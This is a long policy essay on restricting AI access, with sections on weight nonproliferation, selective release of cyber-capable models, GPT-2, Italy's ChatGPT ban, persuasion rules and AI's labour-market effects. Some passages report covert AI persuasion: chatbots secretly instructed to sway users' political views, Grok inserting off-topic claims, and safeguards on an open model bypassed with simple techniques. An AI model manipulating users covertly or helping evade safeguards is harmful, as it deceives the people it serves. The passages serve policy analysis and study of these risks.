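- **Weights.** Companies would guard their weights well enough to stop terrorist groups and disloyal staff. Countries would agree never to publish the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist.
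- **Use.** Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what goes in and out, and check customers' identities, so that a real virologist could still get help.

The proposal is more moderate than the word "nonproliferation" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues don't try to keep weights from China, since security that strict would take years and drive away foreign researchers. They prefer liability to licensing for developers, because good practice changes too fast for a licensing agency to keep up. They don't expect any single safeguard to be enough. In response to the claim that rivals will never cooperate, they point out that the United States worked with both the Soviet Union and China to limit the spread of weapons of mass destruction out of self-interest.

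One case for controlling chips rests on a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its capabilities. This correlation supports using chip controls to keep others behind the most advanced models, but it gives much less support for using them to keep a fixed level of capability out of reach. If the computation needed to reach a given level falls sixfold each year, a group with a thirty-sixth of today's leading computing power can reach today's level in two years, and a group that can download the weights need not train anything. Restricting that capability then depends almost entirely on the agreement not to publish the weights. For AI with the skills of an expert virologist, such an agreement looks worth a great deal of effort, because even a delay of a year or two would give governments time to stockpile protective equipment and prepare vaccines.

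Hendrycks and colleagues are the strongest advocates of restricting access to AI, but they too choose social policy to deal with job loss. They expect automation to move too fast for retraining and to overwhelm existing safety nets, so they propose a tax on AI services, with rebates, and perhaps a share of computing power for every citizen.

Restrictions could also last because, as Leicht argues in *Locked Down*, a state can use advanced AI to enforce its own monopoly by watching for imitators, tracking chips and pulling further ahead. Owning a printing press did not help anyone stop others from printing, but a government that controls the best models and the chips might widen its lead. Leicht regards this as a danger because it would put the most powerful technology in the hands of intelligence agencies and political appointees, and he would accept "a good deal more dangerous misuse" to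 avoid it. Voters may also struggle to undo a lockdown that can last.

### Release to selected partners

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. The company gave it only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. These defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic researchers.

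People disputed from the start whether restricting access would achieve anything. In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that powerful hacking tools were already beyond anyone's control. That was premature, since AISI's tests put GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time, level with closed models from before Mythos Preview. AISI also warned that open developers might not repeat the latest jump so quickly, but by September they largely had. The Chinese company Zhipu AI had published GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques.

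The defenders' head start was therefore about five months. This clearly had some value, but a fix protects only those who install it, and attackers can use it to find the flaw. A report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes how GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Some called October's rush of serious vulnerability disclosures "Black October". By then, the open-model advocate Nathan Lambert was reconsidering his view of the risks. But in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still thought the strain on security teams looked like "the system working", because more people were finding and patching flaws.

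Selective release began as a company's choice, but the US government soon took part. Leicht reports that officials stopped Anthropic from widening access to Glasswing and told OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 models for a while. They also imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 that took it off the market. The government accepted Fable 5's release only after Anthropic demonstrated classifiers that block dangerous requests, a safeguard that would not work for an open model. Mozilla reports that the government also considered banning open weights but decided against it.

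It is hard to see how a program like Glasswing would work for job loss. Its cybersecurity partners could use the model to repair the software it threatened, but nobody can use a translation model to repair the market for translators. Early access could help economists estimate which jobs were at risk, but a legislature would still have to respond, and five months is a short time for that. Also, if only selected companies have the best model for ordinary work, they can cut costs while their competitors can't. Workers at those competitors may then lose their jobs because their employers lose business, rather than because software replaces them.

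### The costs of extraordinary intervention

Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, call a measure "extraordinary" to the extent that it is precautionary, burdens people who aren't directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Voluntary testing before release is modest by this definition, and they think it could give defenders more time. They also call chip export controls modest, but not very useful for keeping capabilities out of circulation.

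The export controls on Fable 5 would seem to score high on all three. A law that limited AI use to protect jobs would score lower, especially if a legislature passed it after layoffs had begun. Kapoor and Narayanan's test therefore counts less against job protection than against emergency action on terrorism. This is surprising, since terrorism could do much more harm, but the test concerns legitimacy and takes little account of how much harm is possible.

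They illustrate the drawbacks of restriction with nuclear weapons. Containing these has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though enriched uranium is hard to make. AI has no such bottleneck, so they expect people to get around each restriction, prompting a harsher one. Limits on releases would lead to licences for models, then to bans on open weights, and possibly to limits on where researchers may travel. They challenge supporters of intervention to say in advance where they would stop. New digital technologies will also keep creating demand for more restrictions, whereas the nuclear regime did not need rebuilding every few years.

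Kapoor and Narayanan give examples of governments that went too far. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post bomb-making information online. The federal government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of the encryption rules, and online banking and shopping now rely on the technology. These cases show that officials can underrate the benefits of a technology they fear. Many people would say, though, that containing nuclear weapons was worth the enormous cost. Kapoor and Narayanan do not estimate what AI restrictions would cost or prevent.

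They also argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, and one technical breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat it. A country that had relied on it would then have no other protection. The argument also applies to jobs. If a government had spent five years holding back AI without setting up income support, workers would face the whole shock at once when the restriction failed.

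Some of the harm from restricting access falls on people with no part in the dispute. Mozilla points to farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves without a phone signal, using a small model stored on the handset, and to a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language, for which there is almost no commercial market. The farmers couldn't use an online service for vetted users, and a company might never build one that meets the broadcaster's needs.

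### GPT-2 and the fear of mass-produced text

A developer has also held back a model for largely social reasons. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs, but said it would not publish the full version because it worried that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading news, spam and abuse. It published a small version with 124 million parameters (weights), then released larger ones in steps: 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

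OpenAI used the nine months for research. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes work with outside partners on how convincing people found the text, how extremists might adapt the model, and how well software could detect its output. In one partner's survey, people rated the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the version one size smaller. The smaller version was already public, so most of the risk, if there was much, was already present before the full release. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, and the company reported no strong evidence of misuse.

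The restriction did not last the nine months. In August, two graduate students at Brown University published their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The copying and the absence of harm make the delay look unnecessary in hindsight. But OpenAI couldn't have foreseen either in February, and the public lost little from the delay because OpenAI was holding back its own research product.

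A company can create an adaptation buffer, but others have to do the adapting. In this case, researchers learned about detection and release, but governments did not use the time to prepare schools or election officials for cheap machine-written text. When ChatGPT made such text common at the end of 2022, most governments had no preparations to build on.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy is a rare case of a whole country losing access to a popular AI tool overnight. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, saying the company had no legal basis for training on such data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later after making changes. The order had nothing to do with jobs, but because it was sudden and applied to one country, economists could compare Italians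 with similar people elsewhere.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in Italy and other European countries. In the first two business days after Italy blocked ChatGPT, Italian output fell by about 50% compared with the other countries, and then recovered. Over the same period, data on Google searches and the anonymous network Tor indicate a clear rise in the use of tools to bypass blocks. The most obvious explanation is that programmers took two days to regain access.

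The size of the fall is somewhat doubtful, since few programmers can have depended on ChatGPT for half their work four months after its launch. In a later version of the study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky used daily data on more than 36,000 users and found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. The evidence that people got around the block is more convincing than any single estimate of its effect on their output.

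Investors seem to have expected the ban to cost companies money. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in Italian companies whose business was more exposed to generative AI returned about 9% less during the ban than shares in less exposed companies. That is a very large effect for the loss of one chatbot for a month. Investors may have feared that the ban would last or spread to other tools. Unrelated news could also account for some of the difference, because the study covers a single event in a small stock market.

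None of these studies measured whether the ban saved anyone's job, and four weeks is too short for employers to change their hiring. The ban also applied to the service, not its customers, and nobody was checking whether Italian companies used ChatGPT through a foreign connection. The case is therefore better evidence about blocking a website than about workplace rules that inspectors could enforce. Still, it suggests that a national block on one tool would do little for workers, because people who wanted the tool got it back within days and today could download an open model instead.

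### Proposals for a moratorium

Some politicians want to limit the supply of computing. In December 2025, US Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on building new AI data centres, citing predictions by technology executives that AI would replace most human work. Sanders said a pause would give democracy a chance to catch up. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to halt construction until national safeguards, including protections for workers, were in place. Congress has not passed it.

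A halt to data centre construction is better suited to slowing job loss than to preventing terrorism, because employers need large amounts of computing every day. It would also make the next generation of frontier models harder to train, and so might delay the loss of jobs that current models can't do. It would not affect weights that people have already downloaded, and existing data centres would keep getting more productive. If better software and replacement chips doubled the work these data centres could do each year, they could do eight times as much after three years. Companies could also rent computing abroad.

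A shortage of computing would not protect the most vulnerable workers, either. It would raise the price of computing, and the users who could pay least would be the first to stop. A student might have to give up a cheap AI tutor, while a bank would go on replacing analysts who earn $150,000 a year.

Others would prohibit AI above a certain level of capability. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition on developing AI that far exceeds human ability until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The statement lists human economic obsolescence and extinction among its concerns. In Toner's terms, this begins as a frontier target, since only a few companies could attempt it. It also avoids the main objection to restricting ordinary tools, because nobody would lose a product they already use.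 For the same reason, it would not change the situation of today's translators. But superintelligence is also a fixed level of ability, and if the cost of reaching it fell as it has for other levels, the prohibition would become harder to enforce each year.

Unlike most restrictions, the Sanders bill ties the end of its pause to Congress passing protections. In the earlier example of a delayed release, six months were worth $7 billion only if the legislature used them. A moratorium that ends when Congress acts gives the AI industry, which has a great deal of money and influence, a reason to want worker protections passed quickly. But if opponents of AI preferred the pause to the laws that would end it, the country could be left with neither new data centres nor protections.

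## Should release rules cover political persuasion?

On present evidence, developers should measure how persuasive their models are but should not withhold models for being persuasive. Today's models can change many people's political views in a single conversation. At least one open-weight model can do this too, so holding back new models would not remove the ability. The effect is limited because people rarely have such conversations, and election law and outside checks on chatbots can do more to keep them rare than release rules can. The case for restriction would be much stronger if a model became so persuasive that people no longer wanted to undo its influence on them.

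### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI once treated persuasion as a reason to hold a model back. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked it alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. The worry was mainly about cost. Strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, and a model could make anything up to its own level of skill almost free. The company set four levels:

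| Level | How persuasive the model is |
| --- | --- |
| Low | As persuasive as a low-quality article |
| Medium | As persuasive as a typical opinion piece, or a conversation with a random person |
| High | As persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place. If the score was still Critical, the company had to stop developing the model.

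In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the category. Nuclear risks moved to a list of topics for further research, but persuasion did not appear even there. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the framework itself describe what the company would rely on instead:

- rules that forbid customers to use its products for political campaigning, lobbying or manipulating political views
- investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations
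- support for C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a piece of media came from, and for bills on the same subject in Florida and California

The first two are controls on OpenAI's own customers, so only the third is the kind of social policy the company said was needed. It was a weak example because the California bill that the framework links to had lapsed in 2024 without becoming law. Also, while provenance records help people spot a forged video, they do nothing about a chatbot that openly argues for a candidate.

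OpenAI did not specify which of its five criteria persuasion failed, but it pointed to its definition of severe harm. That definition has a gap, because a manipulated election could do serious harm without causing deaths, injuries or economic damage.

Fortune (2025) reported that several people praised OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework for its clearer categories, while some critics objected to the removal of persuasion. OpenAI has not restored persuasion to that framework, which it says "remains the foundation" for the most serious risks. The company's Frontier Governance Framework covers "harmful manipulation", including election interference, but it sets no capability thresholds for manipulation as it does for hacking and weapons. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

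Google DeepMind made the opposite choice. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess. Both require the company to assess the risk before release, but neither bans persuasive models, since a company can still decide that its safeguards are good enough.

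### What one conversation can do

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a person or a model that tried to persuade them. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

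The human persuaders included the top performers from an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and competed for a £1,000 prize. Some returned for a second round after training against the AI that had beaten them.

| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group |
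| --- | --- |
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI, limited to human length and speed | About 10 points |
| AI | About 14 points |

Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

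AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to a debater's length and pace, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims had almost no correlation with participants' sense that the other side had lied.

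The effect extended beyond opinions to behavior. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with the control group, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

On OpenAI's original scale, these models are more persuasive than the Medium benchmark of a conversation with a random person. It is unclear whether they reach High, because OpenAI never said how persuasive a "country-wide change agent" is. If OpenAI had kept the category, it would have had to answer that question before releasing its recent models.

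Conversation with a model is more persuasive than the kind of mass-produced text that worried OpenAI in 2019. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, found that talking to a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a message the model had written.

The effects fade, though. In the earlier study, 36% to 42% of the shift remained after a month. In the newer one, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when researchers followed up five to ten months later.

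### How often such conversations happen

In the studies above, researchers paid participants to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people mostly choose their own topics. They built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and gave 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against their users' views of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

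Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation changed support by 21 percentage points, while the secret persuasion changed it by one point, too little to distinguish from chance.

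One reason is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the targeted participants had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, but 40% still never saw one. Mentions also had little effect on those who saw them. The secret mentions were short, and the views of people who had more than twice as many did not shift any further.

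Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, so they expect smaller effects on more familiar issues. But they also told the chatbot to be discreet, and they changed only its instructions. A company that trained a model to persuade might have a larger effect.

People seldom raise elections with chatbots either, even during a campaign. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for a week in late September 2026, shortly before the US midterms. About 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% included a request for advice on how to vote. But the total number of chatbot conversations is very large. If Americans had 200 million in a week, 0.01% would be 20,000 conversations.

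These results weaken the case for release rules, partly because the ability to persuade is already widely available. In a separate test, one open conversation with DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, moved opinion on basic income by 0.56 standard deviations, compared with 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 5, a closed model.

Second, the company that owns a popular chatbot is best placed to persuade people secretly, and a release rule the company writes for itself would not stop it from doing so. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed because the claims were so clearly off topic, but a more careful owner could be harder to catch.

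Velez and colleagues think customers would punish such a company. Participants who used the secretly persuasive chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. But they trusted it just as much and used it about as often during the experiment, so it is unclear how many would have left.

### Can persuaded people undo the harm?

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that society must provide much of the answer to AI persuasion, but thinks OpenAI should have kept tracking it. He sees the point of leaving out harms that people can deal with after they start, but objects that persuasion may not be one of them. Voters can normally change their minds and remove a bad government, but they might not try, "because you (and others) would be persuaded not to", and a persuasive enough model might even convince people that it wasn't persuasive.

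This exposes a problem with OpenAI's fifth criterion, that a harm be immediate or irremediable. A remedy works only if someone is willing to use it, and persuasion can weaken that willingness, which a cyberattack usually doesn't. But persuasion would prevent a remedy only if it lasted and reached most of the people who could reverse it. Current models are far from meeting either condition. Most of their effect disappears within months, and few people have the conversations that produce it. Opponents can also use AI to argue back.

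Persuasion can also become hard to reverse in a more ordinary way, because an election turns temporary opinions into a fixed term of office. Suppose a campaign's chatbot talks to 3% of voters in the final week and persuades a tenth of them to switch from one candidate to the other. The margin changes by 0.6 percentage points, enough to decide a close race. The winner stays in office for years, even if all those voters change back within a month. Persuasion could therefore meet OpenAI's fifth criterion without a superhuman model, though it might still not meet the severity criterion.

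Mowshowitz's case for restriction is strongest at the old Critical level. He argues that if a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest, no social response would be enough, even with advance warning. That seems right, and a developer would need to discover the ability before release. Nothing in the experiments suggests that such a model is close, or even possible, but a company that stops measuring persuasion is less likely to notice if that changes. Mowshowitz would at least have kept persuasion as a research topic, which would require little of OpenAI and would not deprive anyone of a useful model.

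### Labels, warnings and election law

Labels are most useful against forgery. In October 2025, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee published an AI-made video of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, with a small notice in the corner. A viewer who saw the notice could tell that Schumer had not been filmed. OpenAI supports the EU's code of practice on labelling AI-generated content and says people should know whether AI created or edited what they see. But labels seem to do little to make an argument less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues note that researchers have not found that labelling messages reduces their effect, perhaps because a good argument is just as good when a machine makes it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also leave the label off.

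Detection looks more promising for the big public chatbots. Velez and colleagues point out that secret persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so outsiders could ask it the same questions regularly and look for a political shift. Auditors would need to imitate many kinds of user. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot argued for basic income with opponents and against it with supporters, so an auditor who looked only at the average answer might have found no bias. A private chatbot that contacts voters through a messaging app would be much harder to audit, because the auditor might not know it exists.

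Public warnings may work better than labels if they address the motive behind a message. Velez and colleagues cite two 2026 studies suggesting that AI persuades people less after a short lesson on how it persuades, or when they think it is politically biased. Readers have little reason to doubt a message just because a machine wrote it, but they have more if they know it is meant to change their vote. A warning could also make people distrust the large amount of accurate information that chatbots provide.

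Election law is often enforced too late. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. A federal agency fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million eight months later, and a jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. Laws against the content itself can also be struck down. In August 2025, a federal judge overturned two California laws on deceptive AI election material, one on free-speech grounds and the other because federal law protects online platforms.

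Regulating how campaigns reach voters may be easier than regulating what they say. American campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and a law could require them to disclose when a machine is replying and who is paying for it. It could also limit the length and speed of the replies. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, that limit reduced AI's effect by about 30%. Nobody has tried such a limit in an election, though, and a covert foreign campaign would ignore it.

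As a last resort, a country can hold the vote again. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024, after intelligence agencies reported a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, who had unexpectedly come first. Officials barred Georgescu from the new election, which Nicușor Dan won in May 2025. The case bears on Mowshowitz's worry, though chatbots were not the main concern, because the judges could annul the result without first changing the minds of Georgescu's voters.

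Annulling an election is a dangerous remedy because a court can't identify the votes that a campaign changed, and a government could use the same power to discard a result it dislikes. Many voters may also see the annulment as stealing the election. Rerunning a vote is therefore a poor substitute for preventing the manipulation, and having that option doesn't make the harm easy to repair.

### Would wide access be fairer?

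Karnofsky would look more closely at a model if it greatly increased the number of people a campaign could persuade per dollar. But he worries that a ban on political persuasion, which OpenAI and Anthropic had when he wrote in 2024, could tilt elections towards campaigns that break it. To enforce the ban evenly, a developer would have to stop even determined governments from stealing the weights or tricking the model. He thinks the best protection in some cases might be to let everyone use AI for persuasion.

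Open-weight models have strengthened this argument, because rule-breakers no longer need to steal a model. If only companies with closed models don't allow them to help with campaigns, a candidate who follows those companies' rules has to use a weaker model or none, while a foreign influence operation can download an open one.

Karnofsky has one reservation, that wide access could make it easier to turn money or computing power into political power. Hackenburg and colleagues think cheap persuasion might help a small charity compete with richer rivals, but might also favour large organisations or the AI companies, which can decide what positions their models will argue for. The field experiment suggests that money would still matter a great deal. Wide access would give every campaign a skilled persuader, but voters' attention would remain scarce, and a campaign with ten times the budget could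 buy far more of it. Limits on campaign spending would address that advantage more directly than limits on models.

None of these experiments measured the cost of changing a vote, which Karnofsky's tripwire depends on. He suggests asking professional persuaders to use a new model as well as they can, then comparing their cost per vote with that of television advertising or canvassing. Developers could publish the result for each major model without promising to withhold any model. Election officials would then have some warning before campaigns use it.

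## How much has AI disrupted work so far?

AI has not caused mass unemployment in the United States. The harm researchers can see is mostly among people in their early twenties, whom employers now hire less often for jobs that AI can partly do. Researchers are still uncertain how much of this is due to AI and whether it will spread to experienced workers.

### The main figures

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. That is low by historical standards, but the rate counts only people who have no job and are looking for one. A translator who takes a worse job in a shop or stops looking for work is not counted as unemployed.

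The loss of 6,000 jobs is also less alarming than it sounds. Economists used to say that a healthy economy added 150,000 to 200,000 jobs a month. According to the staffing firm 4 Corner Resources, the Federal Reserve economists Seth Murray and Ivan Vidangos estimate that fewer than 10,000 new jobs a month will keep unemployment steady in 2026, because the population is growing slowly.

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI from May 2023 through October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month in the United States, where roughly 160 million people work. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave.

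Goldman also models AI's net effect on jobs, and in June estimated a loss of about 11,000 a month in the affected industries. Its estimate for 2025 was a loss of 5,000 to 10,000 a month in the most exposed industries (Allwork.Space, 2026), so the effect may be growing. Against these losses, Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few graphic designers could take them.

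The largest estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. They used the growth in white-collar employment from 2005 to 2019 to project how many such jobs there would be today. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the projection is about 33.4 million, 1.5 million more than the actual number of about 31.9 million. Only about 700,000 of the missing jobs existed in April 2023 and have since gone. The rest were projected but never created.

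Call centres are a useful early test because chatbots do much of the same work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts the industry's worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after no such declines between 2009 and the peak. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in line with other office employment until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or shrank while other office employment kept growing. Of the call-centre workers there who change jobs, only 10.8% move into better-paid technical and software roles, and half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

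Other reports, however, describe growth in outsourcing. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) cites the industry association's count that outsourcing firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025. In *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, Rogelberg quotes the economist Torsten Slok, who thinks AI is helping the overseas industry expand. This growth is partly compatible with the decline in call centres. The Philippine figure includes IT and back-office work, and some call-centre work may have moved abroad from rich countries, where the decline began. But if overseas call centres are growing as fast as Rogelberg reports, Revelio's global figure is hard to explain.

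Surveys of AI use at work seem to disagree even more. The Census Bureau finds that 25.0% of US businesses use AI, while Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) finds that 53% of employees do. One reason is that the Census figure counts every business equally, regardless of size. Suppose nine firms have ten workers each and don't use AI, and a tenth firm has 910 workers and does. Only 10% of the firms use AI, but 91% of the workers are employed by a firm that uses it.

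Gallup also defines AI use broadly, so its 53% includes anyone who uses AI at work a few times a year. Only 16% use it daily. The trend in the Census figures is hard to interpret too, because in November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function instead of only in producing goods and services.

AI use has had little effect on staffing so far. *What is really happening to jobs*, a review from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, finds that most companies that use AI do so in one or two parts of the business, or only occasionally. In the Census data, 5% of firms report any effect on employment, with equal numbers reporting gains and losses.

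### Why it is hard to blame AI, or clear it

A company can choose how to explain its layoffs, and "we are adopting AI" may please investors more than "we hired too many people in 2021". SIEPR notes that some layoffs blamed on AI seem to come from over-hiring during the pandemic or from a wish to save money for AI investment.

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the planned job cuts that employers blame on AI, and its figures swing too much to reflect the technology alone. The monthly count fell 97% in five months, from a record 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October. A few large companies may account for much of May's total, and others may have stopped mentioning AI once it became unpopular, so the count could be too high or too low.

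Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, argues that companies are spending the money for these jobs on AI, whether or not AI does the work. The difference matters for policy because if companies are cutting staff to pay for data centres, they may hire again when the building boom ends, but they probably won't if software does the work.

Estimates of missing jobs depend heavily on the employment trend assumed without AI. If white-collar employment would have grown 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 even without AI, the expected total after seven years would be about 2%, or 700,000 jobs, lower. That would cut the estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs by nearly half. Slow population growth makes a slowdown of that size plausible. The researchers acknowledge that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

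People who don't get hired because of AI are the hardest to count. If an appliance maker's translator retires and the company gives the work to an AI model, nobody is laid off and no vacancy appears. The graduate who would have taken the job may be unemployed or working in a café.

SIEPR finds that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points among those in the least exposed. But this comparison leaves out graduates who have never had a job, because official statistics assign unemployed people to an occupation by their last job. Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years.

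### Young workers in exposed jobs

A better way to isolate AI's effect is to compare people whose work AI can do with similar people whose work it can't. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) does this with records from the payroll company ADP. It follows the same firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, and compares workers of the same age across these groups.

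Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell about 11% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while employment in the other three-fifths rose about 10%. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%.

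The shortfall comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of occupation using Anthropic's data on what people ask its chatbot to do.

The 19% figure does not mean that 19% of these young people are out of work. Suppose each group has 100 workers, and five who would have become programmers become electricians instead. The exposed group now has 95 workers and the other has 105, a shortfall of almost 10%, although everyone has a job. Such career changes can still leave people worse off, but they require a different policy response than unemployment does.

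There are good reasons to think AI is part of the cause. The gap kept widening after interest rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or account for remote work. High interest rates also wouldn't obviously hurt younger workers more than older ones, or hurt jobs that AI automates more than jobs it assists.

But the evidence has weaknesses. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education and is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Some of the divergence also began before people used generative AI widely. They call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

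SIEPR cites two papers in which hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. With extra controls, an earlier version of the payroll study found no notable decline among entry-level workers until 2024. By then the models were much better and more companies used them. Interest rates and over-hiring therefore probably explain much of the early fall, and AI probably explains more of what has happened since.

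Studies that compare companies are more encouraging. Firms that bought business AI tools increased employment by 10% over the next two years, according to research by the payments company Ramp that SIEPR cites. But companies that are already growing are more likely to buy new software, so this doesn't show that AI creates jobs. A large Danish study linked workers' use of AI to their employers' records and found that AI had changed their tasks but not yet their employment, hours or pay. This is stronger evidence, but it doesn't rule out a later effect on hiring.

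Fortune (2026) reports another explanation from Slok, who thinks young people are struggling because companies are neither hiring nor firing much, regardless of AI. This would explain why it is hard to get a first job, but not why it has become so much harder in occupations exposed to AI than in others.

### Will the effects stay slow?

These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI will take decades to transform the economy. A model may be able to translate a manual today, but the appliance maker still has to connect the model to its publishing system, decide who checks the safety warnings, and settle who is liable for a mistake. The history of personal computers supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. SIEPR points out that companies invested heavily in these computers in the 1980s, but the gains did not show up in the economy until the late 1990s, after companies had bought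 better software, retrained staff and reorganised.

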